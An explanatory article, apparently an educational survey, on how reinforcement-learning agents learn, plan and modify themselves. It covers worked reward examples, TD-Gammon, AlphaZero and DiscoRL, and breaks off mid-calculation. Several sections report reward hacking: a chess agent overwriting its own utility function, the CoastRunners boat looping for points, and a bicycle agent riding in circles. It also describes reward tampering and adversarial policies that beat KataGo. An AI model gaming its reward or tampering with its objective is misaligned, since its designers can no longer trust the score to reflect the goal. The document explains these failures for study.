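# How AI Agents Learn, Plan and Rewrite Themselves from Feedback

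## Rewards, policies and what changes when an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts itself so that actions with better numbers become more likely, without being shown the correct action. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), traces the idea back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1948 that people could train a machine with rewards and punishments, and to the checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959, which improved with practice. Engineers have since applied the method to robots and to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some recent systems use the same kind of feedback to rewrite their own instructions or program code.

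In this field, an agent is a system that observes a situation, acts, and receives feedback on the result. The number it receives as feedback is called the reward, and a negative reward is called a penalty.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a clinic. The main road always takes five minutes. The park route takes three, but the park gate is locked on one morning in four. When it is locked, the robot finds out after two minutes, drives back to the depot and takes the road, for a total of nine minutes. The robot receives a reward of 10 on delivery and 0 for every minute before that.

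In one turn of the loop, the robot observes that it is at the depot with a parcel (the situation), picks a route (the action), collects rewards on the way, and then revises some of the numbers it has stored (the update). The next morning it chooses again, using the revised numbers.

So far a slow trip earns as much as a fast one, since both end with a reward of 10. Discounting is what makes speed matter. The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

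G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 and steps of one minute, a trip through the open park earns rewards of 0, 0 and 10, for a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.10. The road gives a return of 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56, and the trip with the locked gate gives 0.9⁸ × 10 = 4.30. Only the next reward would count if γ were 0, while a delivery would be worth the same whenever it came if γ were 1.

The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "road nine times in ten, park once". The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy, and each action has a value in the same sense. The park's value is 0.75 × 8.10 + 0.25 × 4.30 = 7.15, which is higher than the road's 6.56 even though one park trip in four goes badly. The robot has to estimate these values, and the simplest method is to average the past returns for each route and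 take the route with the higher average.

That method can go wrong on the first day. If the gate is locked on the first park trip, the park's average is 4.30. One trip by road then gives 6.56, and the robot always takes the road from then on. The park's estimate stays at 4.30 because only another trip through the park could correct it. A reward gives information only about the action the agent took, and it can't strengthen a behaviour the agent never produces. So agents need exploration, which means sometimes choosing an action other than the one that currently looks best. If the robot picks a route at random on one trip in ten, it will eventually enter the park again, and two trips with the gate open will bring the average to (4.30 + 8.10 + 8.10) / 3 = 6.83, enough to change its preference. The right amount of exploration depends on how noisy the rewards are and how many trips remain.

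Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. When the robot arrives after nine minutes, it has just driven competently along the main road, but the choice that delayed it was entering the park at the start. Averaging over whole trips handles this crudely, by crediting the entire trip with its return. An agent that also keeps values for the points along the way can do better. Two minutes into the park, just before the gate comes into view, the value is 8.83. When the gate turns out to be locked, the value drops to 5.31. The robot can assign that loss to its decision to enter the park immediately, rather than waiting for the delivery.

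In all of this, the robot learns from trips it has already made. Planning means predicting the results of possible courses of action and comparing them before acting. With a map and the gate's opening hours, the robot could calculate this morning's returns before leaving the depot and choose correctly the first time. If the map were wrong, the plan could be wrong too.

Feedback can also adjust the policy directly, without the agent keeping averages. In *Watch a Brain Learn*, Bhatia and Banerjee (2026) built an animated creature with four simulated neurons, two for eyes and two for flippers, whose behaviour depends on three numbers. Before every try, the numbers change a little at random. If the try goes better than earlier ones, the numbers shift in the direction of the change, and if it goes worse, they shift the other way. The creature was first rewarded for time spent in the light. After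 50 tries it meandered, after 250 it moved fast but veered away from the light at the last moment, and after 500 it charged at the light and could not stop. By 2,000 it followed the light closely. The stage at 250 shows that early in training, behaviour can look like the opposite of what is rewarded. Bhatia and Banerjee then changed only the reward. Creatures rewarded for avoiding the light learned to flee or stay still, and creatures rewarded for approaching it at speed learned to charge.

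A language model fits the same scheme. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible next pieces. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities.

### What feedback can change

Feedback changed two averages in the robot and three connection strengths in the animated creature. An agent built on a language model has more parts to change. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary program code that composes the model's prompts, calls tools and keeps track of the task. *EvoViM* (2026), a paper on agents that explore by sight, distinguishes agents that learn by updating the model's weights from agents that leave the model frozen and revise the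 prompts, tools and code around it. Some agents also improve the procedure that makes the revisions. Ren and colleagues consider updating the weights slower and harder to undo than revising the prompts, tools and code, but more stable.

The table lists kinds of change from most to least familiar, using the delivery robot as the example. Self-modification means a lasting change that a system makes to its own instructions, learning rule, objective or code.

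| What feedback changes | In the delivery robot | Self-modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates or weights | The park's average rises from 4.30 to 6.83 | No |
| A plan for the task in hand | At the locked gate, the robot works out a new route | No |
| Written instructions kept for later tasks | It writes itself a note to check the opening hours, and reads it every morning | Yes |
| The learning rule | It starts to count recent trips more heavily than old ones | Yes |
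| The program code | It rewrites its route-finding program | Yes |
| The objective | It replaces "deliver quickly" with another goal | Yes |

The first row is marked "no" because the robot follows the same policy throughout, even though it behaves differently after it has learned. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines a policy as a rule that maps the agent's whole history to its next action. An ordinary learner, such as one that uses Q-learning (a standard method that keeps a value estimate for each action in each situation), follows one such rule from beginning to end. Its estimates summarize its history, so the same history would always lead to the same action. New program code can produce a different action from the same history, so the paper counts the Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any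 part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite would be beneficial, as able to change its policy.

The second and third rows differ in whether the change lasts. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that write software: repairing a faulty patch changes the product, but the agent itself changes only if it retains something that guides later work. Retained changes can also be wrong. If a robot meets a locked gate one Monday and notes "closed on Mondays", it will repeat the mistake every Monday after that.

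The term "self-improving" has no settled meaning in the field, so its use in a paper's title is a poor guide to what changed in the agent. Ren and colleagues class Samuel's checkers program as a learning system, not a self-improving one, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. They write that true self-improvement requires a system to inspect and rewrite its own logic, heuristics or learning algorithms. Yet the formal framework in the same survey also counts updates to a model's weights as self-improvement, provided the agent itself brings them about.

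Everitt and colleagues illustrate the last row with a thought experiment. A generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface, and its designer intends it to look for good moves. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, with one that always returns 1. The agent then gets a perfect score whatever happens on the board.

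### When the reward is not the goal

A score can stop reflecting the goal it was meant to measure even when the system has no bugs. Suppose a call centre wants satisfied customers and pays its staff a bonus for every call they finish within five minutes. At first the bonus works, because staff who know the answers finish sooner. Then someone notices that they can also earn it by hanging up on difficult callers. Call length was a proxy reward, a measurable signal used in place of what the designers want. Hanging up is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers did not intend.

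*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the common ways of rewarding language models all rely on proxies, whether the signal comes from people's judgements, another model's judgements or automatic checks such as software tests. It connects this problem with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, answers with a high proxy reward tend to be better. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the examples behind the proxy, where a high reward may no longer indicate a better answer. A single number also hides differences in behaviour, since a check that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a fabricated one.

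None of this requires the agent to understand its reward. The staff member who hangs up knows about the bonus, but a learning algorithm strengthens whatever behavior tended to come before a high reward, however the agent arrived at it. Reward-seeking and reward tampering go further. In reward-seeking, an agent reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that reasoning. In reward tampering, it changes the process that produces the reward.

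### The reward hypothesis

The call centre could have chosen a better measure. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that a good enough one always exists. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If he is right, failures like the call centre's always come from choosing the wrong number, never from having a goal that no number can capture.

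Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answered by working out exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, that is, sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over such histories. Five conditions on the preferences then decide the matter:

1. Completeness. Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. "I cannot compare them" is not an available answer.
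2. Transitivity. Preferences do not run in circles.
3. Independence. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that pays a banana or chocolate.
4. Continuity. If the apple is best and the chocolate worst, there is some gamble between those two that is exactly as good as a certain banana.
5. Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that belongs to that step. It can weaken the preference but not reverse it.

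The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they already give every whole history a utility, u. One could then define the reward for each step as the utility it adds, but computing that might take a memory of everything that had happened before. The fifth condition removes the need. By the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, the preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a reward r that depends on the latest step alone (a Markov reward) such that, for a step t followed by a history h,

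u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

This is the discounted return from the delivery robot example, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The theorem has also been published in the proof-checking language Lean.

Ordinary preferences can break the conditions. Suppose the robot's owner wants it to take the road one way and the park the other, in either order. Coming home by road should then score higher if the robot went out through the park than if it went out by road. No reward that depends only on the homeward trip can make that distinction. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (2021)* showed that there are tasks of this sort that no Markov reward can express, and Bowling and colleagues trace this one to the fifth condition. The problem is easily fixed by including the outward route in what counts as the robot's present situation.

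Limits are harder to accommodate. Suppose the robot's goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping the average number of complaints under a ceiling. Routine A stays under the ceiling. Routine B delivers more parcels but goes slightly over, so A is preferable. If the robot instead spends half its days on a third routine that draws very few complaints, and the other half on A or B, both mixtures stay under the ceiling and the one with B delivers more. Mixing the same routine into both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

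Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that no single Markov reward can express certain tasks that involve several objectives, aversion to risk, or modal requirements, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. This is compatible with the result of Bowling and colleagues, who identify the conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward to express it. The tasks in Skalse and Abate's proofs don't meet those conditions. The remaining dispute is whether such goals are reasonable, which is not a mathematical question.

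Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but argue that living things violate two of its axioms. They say completeness fails because nothing ranks grass against grasshoppers, each viable in its own niche. They say independence fails because an animal's needs, such as a tolerable body temperature, are limits to stay within rather than quantities to maximise. The second argument is stronger, and the same structure appears in the complaints ceiling and in many human instructions ("as fast as you can, but safely"). The first seems to concern evolution more than any agent, and it is not obvious that evolution has preferences for the axiom to apply to.

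Bowling and colleagues cover both the case where the preferences are the agent's own and the usual case in engineering, where they belong to a designer who sends the agent rewards. They also supply an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward from preferences that meet the conditions. But designers seldom have preferences ready for behaviour they have not yet imagined. For example, a manager who had thought to rank hanging up on a caller against taking eight minutes to solve the problem would not have based pay on the length of the call.

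## Game-playing programs that learn and plan from the score

Programs that play board games largely avoid this difficulty because the rules define which outcomes are better. If a program receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the reward measures exactly what its designer wants. But the reward comes only at the end of the game. People usually take 50 to 60 moves to finish a game of backgammon, and the result does not show which of those moves decided it.

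### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning deals with the delay by comparing each estimate with the one that follows it, so that the program can learn before the game is over. After going from position s to position s′, the program applies this rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate of the value of s, and the arrow means the result on the right replaces it. r is the reward received on the way to s′, and γ is the discount factor. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that takes the last step into account. When the delivery robot found the gate locked and its value dropped from 8.83 to 5.31, the error was −3.52.

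Suppose a short game passes through an opening position A, a middle position B and a late position C, and then ends in a win worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let every estimate start at 0.5. In the first game, the steps from A to B and from B to C change nothing, because the estimates on both sides are equal. Only the last step produces an error. A finished game has a value of 0, since no more rewards can follow, so the update is

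V(C) ← 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.75.

If the second game takes the same course, the step from B now leads to a position with a higher estimate:

V(B) ← 0.5 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.75 − 0.5) = 0.625.

In the third game the change reaches the opening:

V(A) ← 0.5 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.625 − 0.5) = 0.5625.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the first win | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
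| After the second win | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| After the third win | 0.5625 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |

Losses travel back in the same way. If the program wins from C only three times in four, its estimate for C will eventually hover around 0.75.

This kind of learning depends on the reward at the end of the game. Samuel's checkers program also adjusted its estimate of each position towards its estimates of later positions, but it received no reward for winning. It could have made its estimates perfectly consistent by giving every position the same value, which would have been useless for choosing moves. Samuel saw the program get worse during long sessions of play against itself.

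### TD-Gammon

Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ possible positions, far too many for a table of values. Gerald Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a program that used a neural network instead. The network took in a description of the board and estimated each side's chance of winning, with separate outputs for a "gammon", a win at double stakes. The program used the temporal-difference error to adjust the network's weights, so an update after one position also changed the estimates for similar positions.

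Tesauro used a version of the rule called TD(λ), which also uses each error to correct estimates further back. The factor λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction shrinks with distance. With λ = 0.5, the first win in the example above would have raised C by 0.25, B by 0.125 and A by 0.0625.

According to *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the program's reward was zero on every move except a winning one, with no discounting. The program got nothing for hitting an opponent's piece or building a blockade, so it avoided the problems that rewards for partial progress can cause.

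To choose a move, the program listed the roughly 20 ways of playing its dice roll, had the network evaluate each resulting position, and chose the move that led to the best one. The same network played both sides. Its weights were random at first, so early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves until one side won almost by accident. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned simple ideas, such as hitting the opponent and not leaving single pieces exposed. It needed tens of thousands of games to learn ideas that depend on context. For example, holding point 7 is useful early as a block but becomes a liability once the rest of a player's pieces are home.

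The program always took the move that looked best, an approach that led the delivery robot into a permanent mistake. Tesauro thinks the dice helped here by pushing games into positions the program would not have chosen, which provided much of the exploration.

The textbook lists the results by version:

| Version | Games against itself | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 300,000 | Other programs | Tied for best |
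| 1.0 | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and others | 13 points down after 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Various grandmasters | 7 points down after 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | 1 point down after 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Neil Kazaros | 6 points up after 20 games |

According to Tesauro's own article, the best network that started with no knowledge of backgammon strategy trained on 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. From version 1.0 on, the network also received features Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade, so its results against champions do not come from learning from the score alone.

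Matches of 20 to 50 games are too short to rank players this close in strength. Experts trust rollouts more, in which a computer plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice. The rollouts supported TD-Gammon in several places where it disagreed with the experts, though a program's rollouts of its own recommendations aren't entirely independent evidence. Tournament play was a better test. For about 30 years, experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always moved a piece to a spot where the opponent might hit it, hoping to build a strong position there. TD-Gammon rated moving one of the two rearmost pieces higher, which a program trained to copy experts would have been unlikely to do. A few top players tried this move after Robertie published the analysis in 1992, and won with it. By 1995 the old play had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

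### AlphaZero and MuZero

From version 2.0, TD-Gammon also planned, considering the opponent's possible rolls and replies before each move. According to the abstract of *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), the program rivaled human experts without lookahead and surpassed the best of them with a little. This search affected which moves the program played but not how it learned.

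AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, use search to train the network as well. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The program then goes through four steps:

1. It plays out many lines of play in a tree that starts at the current position. At each point in the tree it follows the move with the highest score Q + cP√N / (1 + n). Q is the average value found after that move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant.
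2. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value. The program adds this to the averages of all the moves that led there, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.
3. After hundreds of such lines, the program plays a move, favouring those the search tried most often.
4. When the game is over, training pulls the network's move probabilities towards the shares of tries in the search, and its value towards the actual result.

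Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3. After 16 tries, the search has tried A 12 times, with an average value of −0.1, and B four times, with an average of 0.3. With c = 1, A scores −0.1 + 0.7 × 4/13 = 0.12 and B scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.54, so the search tries B next. By the end it might have tried A 20 times and B 80 times. Training then moves the network's probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 towards 0.2 and 0.8.

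The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it evaluates positions several moves later, when more of a move's consequences are visible. Training teaches the network to immediately give the answer that the search found by examining hundreds of lines of play. The next search starts from those improved probabilities and can improve on them again. The game's final result keeps this process tied to actual wins and losses, as the reward for winning did in TD-Gammon.

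AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. DeepMind (2017) reported that it won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives its rating after 40 days of training as 5,185, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. After 19 hours of training, its play showed the fundamentals of Go, such as which groups of stones can survive. AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The best chess programs were already superhuman, but *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes that people had tuned them so closely to chess that adapting them to anything else took a lot of work.

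AlphaZero still needs the rules, because its search has to compute which position follows each move. MuZero, DeepMind's next program, learns a model to use in place of the rules. One part of its network turns its observations into a list of numbers, and another predicts how an action will change that list and what reward will follow. The search uses these predictions. The model only has to give the right rewards, values and move probabilities, so it can leave out any detail of the board that doesn't affect them. But the learned model can be wrong, like the delivery robot's map.

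### An agent that learned to plan without a planner

In AlphaZero and MuZero, engineers wrote the search procedure. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* whether an agent can develop something similar on its own. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

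The agent had no search procedure and no separate model of the game. Its network had three layers with a memory and ran through them three times before each move. Earlier experiments had shown that such agents solve more puzzles if they have to stand still for a few steps first. This suggests planning, though a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same effect. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for plans, for signs that the agent evaluates those plans by their consequences, and for signs that the plans influence what it does.

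The researchers looked for plans using linear probes, which are very simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. The right answers depend on the agent's future moves, so they are known only when the puzzle is over. Each probe's input was just the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. The probes still did far better than others given the board itself, which indicates that they were reading answers the network had already computed.

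The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes changed as the network kept computing. In one puzzle, the arrows first followed a promising route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. Several routes grew at a time, some forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. The predictions became more accurate when Bush and colleagues gave the agent extra time to compute by making it stand still for five steps.

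They then changed the plans to test whether the agent's behaviour would change too. They built puzzles with a short solution and a long one, and the agent normally chose the short one. To steer it the long way, they added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the whole puzzle the long way. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

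| What the intervention redirected | Layer | Success with the probe's pattern | Success with a random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one pattern to another, so the result for boxes in the first layer is fairly weak. The gap in the third layer is too large to explain that way. The plans the probes showed also changed after the interventions, which suggests that the agent was following a different plan and that its behavior wasn't just being disrupted.

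The agent's development during training is also consistent with this. Bush and colleagues examined a checkpoint after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. At checkpoints where the probes could read the plans better, the agent solved more extra puzzles when it had time to stand still first.

Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent plans, and the evidence is strong for two of their three conditions. The evidence for the third, that the agent evaluates its plans, is weaker because it consists mostly of examples in which the agent replaces a bad route with a better one. The conclusion also depends on the definition of planning. Many researchers require an explicit model of the agent's surroundings, whereas Bush and colleagues only require that the agent somehow predict the consequences of its actions. By that standard, training on reward can produce a planning procedure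 just by changing the network's weights. It is still unknown whether this would happen in an ordinary network outside puzzles of this kind.

### DiscoRL: learning the learning rule

In all these programs, people decided how a reward should change the agent. For example, the temporal-difference rule moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′) because researchers chose that target. DiscoRL, a system built at Google DeepMind, learns what the targets should be (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025, *Nature*).

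DiscoRL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns to play a game. Its network produces a policy, the usual estimates of each action's value, and other predictions with no predefined meaning. A meta-network takes in a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended. It produces targets for the policy and the predictions, and the agent's weights change to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The meta-network is the learning rule, and it starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it.

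The outer loop improves the rule. Suppose the rule had only one adjustable number, the step size α. One could train some agents with α = 0.10 and others with α = 0.11, see which group ended up with higher returns, and move α in that direction. DiscoRL adjusts all the weights of the meta-network at once, and it calculates the direction instead of trying out each change. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a reader's summary of the *Nature* article, gives the calculation in simplified form:

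∇<sub>η</sub>J ≈ E[(∇<sub>η</sub>θ)(∇<sub>θ</sub>J)]

Here η is the meta-network's weights, θ is an agent's weights, and J is the agent's return. The first factor measures how a small change in the rule would have changed what the agent learned, and the second measures how that change in the agent would have affected its return. E averages over many agents that play different games but share the same rule.

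The first rule produced this way, Disco57, was developed on 57 Atari video games. According to the summary, it scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than any earlier rule designed by people. The score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score. But the outer loop had worked only to improve results on these same games, so results on other games are a better test.

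Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on games that had not been used to develop it. New agents learned each game from scratch, but the learning rule stayed fixed. According to the summary, Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. It also came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a long and notoriously difficult dungeon game, without rewards or subtasks designed for that game. A second rule, Disco103, was developed on Atari, ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional environments. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better elsewhere. It reached human level in the survival game Crafter and came close to MuZero's performance in Sokoban, although neither game had been used to develop it.

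The gain from more varied games suggests that the rule captured something general about learning. Some of its predictions rose shortly before large rewards, and others carried information about how random the agent's later choices would be. The rule also learned to use later predictions to set earlier targets, as temporal-difference learning does, although nobody had programmed it to. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had earlier described a rule that developed a similar mechanism on toy problems and carried over to Atari with more modest results.

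People still designed the agent's network, the meta-network, the way an agent moves towards its targets, and the procedure for improving the rule. They also chose the games, and with them the rewards. The outer loop looks for rules that lead to higher scores, so it cannot detect whether a score measures the wrong thing. Developing Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 of Google's specialised processor cores.

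An agent in a new game follows the rule it was given, and only the outer loop, which the researchers ran beforehand, can change that rule, so it would be a stretch to say that the agents rewrite themselves. The rule is also hard to read because it is a set of network weights. One alternative is to have a language model propose new rules as program code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared approaches of this kind on the interpretability and performance of the results. Some agents go further and edit their own code.

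### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go programs far stronger than any human have a weakness that an amateur can learn to exploit, even though Go has a true score. If reward hacking comes from a gap between the measure and the goal, such a game should be safe, because a program can't win in a way that doesn't count as winning.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program with openly available code. KataGo learns from games against itself, much as AlphaZero does. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its reward was a true score, since it had to win real games.

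The adversary's strategy is now known as the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of its opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo misjudges the danger and fails to defend the ring in time. One version of the adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 KataGo network that examined 4,096 positions per move. Even with more planning, up to ten million positions per move, KataGo could still lose to the attack. The adversary wasn't a good Go player in general. One of the researchers, a strong player himself, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly without a computer's help.

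KataGo lost because of the games it learned from. Their results were correct, but KataGo had played those games against itself, and its users want a program that can beat anyone. The delivery robot's reward was also accurate when the robot misjudged the park. Neither case is reward hacking, and KataGo was playing to win when it lost.

If the only problem is that some positions were missing from training, training on them should help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

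KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions typical of the attack. The resulting network never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computation as the defence had, its win rate went back up to 92%. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. This attacker won 91% of its games against a network that examined 512 positions per move, well above the number needed for superhuman play. The developers added examples of the new attacks to the training, but a further cyclic attacker still won 56% of its games against a later network, even when that network examined 65,536 positions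 per move.

The second defence trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, KataGo usually won more than 95% of its games against attackers it had already met. But the last attacker won 42% of its games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. It won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. This attacker did worse when KataGo searched more, so the defensive training had given some protection.

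The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network builds its representation of the board from small neighbouring patches, so it seemed possible that it would have trouble with a ring that runs across much of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at a professional level but also lost to cyclic attacks.

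Having ruled out the type of network, they consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays an opponent with the same habits may never have to learn what is wrong with them. Tesauro had warned in 1995 that in games without dice, a program that plays itself might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Programs like AlphaZero add random noise to their choices in training, one of the remedies he suggested, but the noise evidently did not produce enough rings.

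Self-play can't be the whole explanation, though. In the arms race, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against an attacker that used rings, and it still lost to rings with a slightly different group of stones inside. These variations make little difference to a human player, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation. KataGo had thousands of examples, each with a true score, and it seems to have learned only about those particular rings.

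## A racing boat and a bicycle: rewards written by hand

The rules of Go define winning. Most tasks have no such rule, so a designer has to choose what to reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a first-hand account of the best-known example of a bad choice, which comes from a video game.

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most people take its aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for moving along the course. OpenAI wanted to compare learning algorithms on racing games and used the game's score as the reward. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, which was reasonable because a player who races along the route comes across the targets on the way.

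The trained agent did not finish the race. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, repeatedly caught fire and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. Human players want to finish whatever their score is, so for them scoring well and finishing went together, but the agent's training used only the score.

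### Rewards for partial progress

An untrained agent may never finish its task, so rewarding only finishing, which might seem safer, can leave it with no rewards to learn from. If a task takes ten correct actions in a row and the agent picks each one at random from four, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. TD-Gammon avoided this problem because even random backgammon eventually produces a winner.

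Designers therefore often add rewards for partial progress, a practice known as reward shaping. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on 12 tabletop tasks, such as picking up objects and plugging in a charger. The robots succeeded 17% of the time on average when rewarded only for success, and 74% of the time with hand-written rewards for partial progress.

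In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv's Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998) describes the balancing. The agent received the bicycle's tilt, the angle of the handlebars and how fast these were changing. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

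A beginner falls constantly, so the penalty for falling gave the agent plenty to learn from. A beginner reaches a distant goal by luck much less often. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but at first they did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen's lecture on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quotes their description of the result. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected rewards while approaching the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

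### When circling pays better than arriving

For example, suppose a rider starts at corner A of a square and moves one corner per step, from A to B to C to D and back to A. The goal is one step beyond C, so at C the rider can either move to the goal or continue to D. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The direct ride has a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.10, and circling forever has a return of 0.

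Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 4 for every step that brings the rider nearer to the goal. The steps from A to B, from B to C and from C to the goal all earn it. The direct ride is then worth

4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × (4 + 10) = 18.94.

A lap of the square earns 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.60. It takes four steps, so each lap counts 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 times as much as the one before. Circling forever is worth

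7.60 × (1 + 0.6561 + 0.6561² + …) = 7.60 / (1 − 0.6561) = 22.10.

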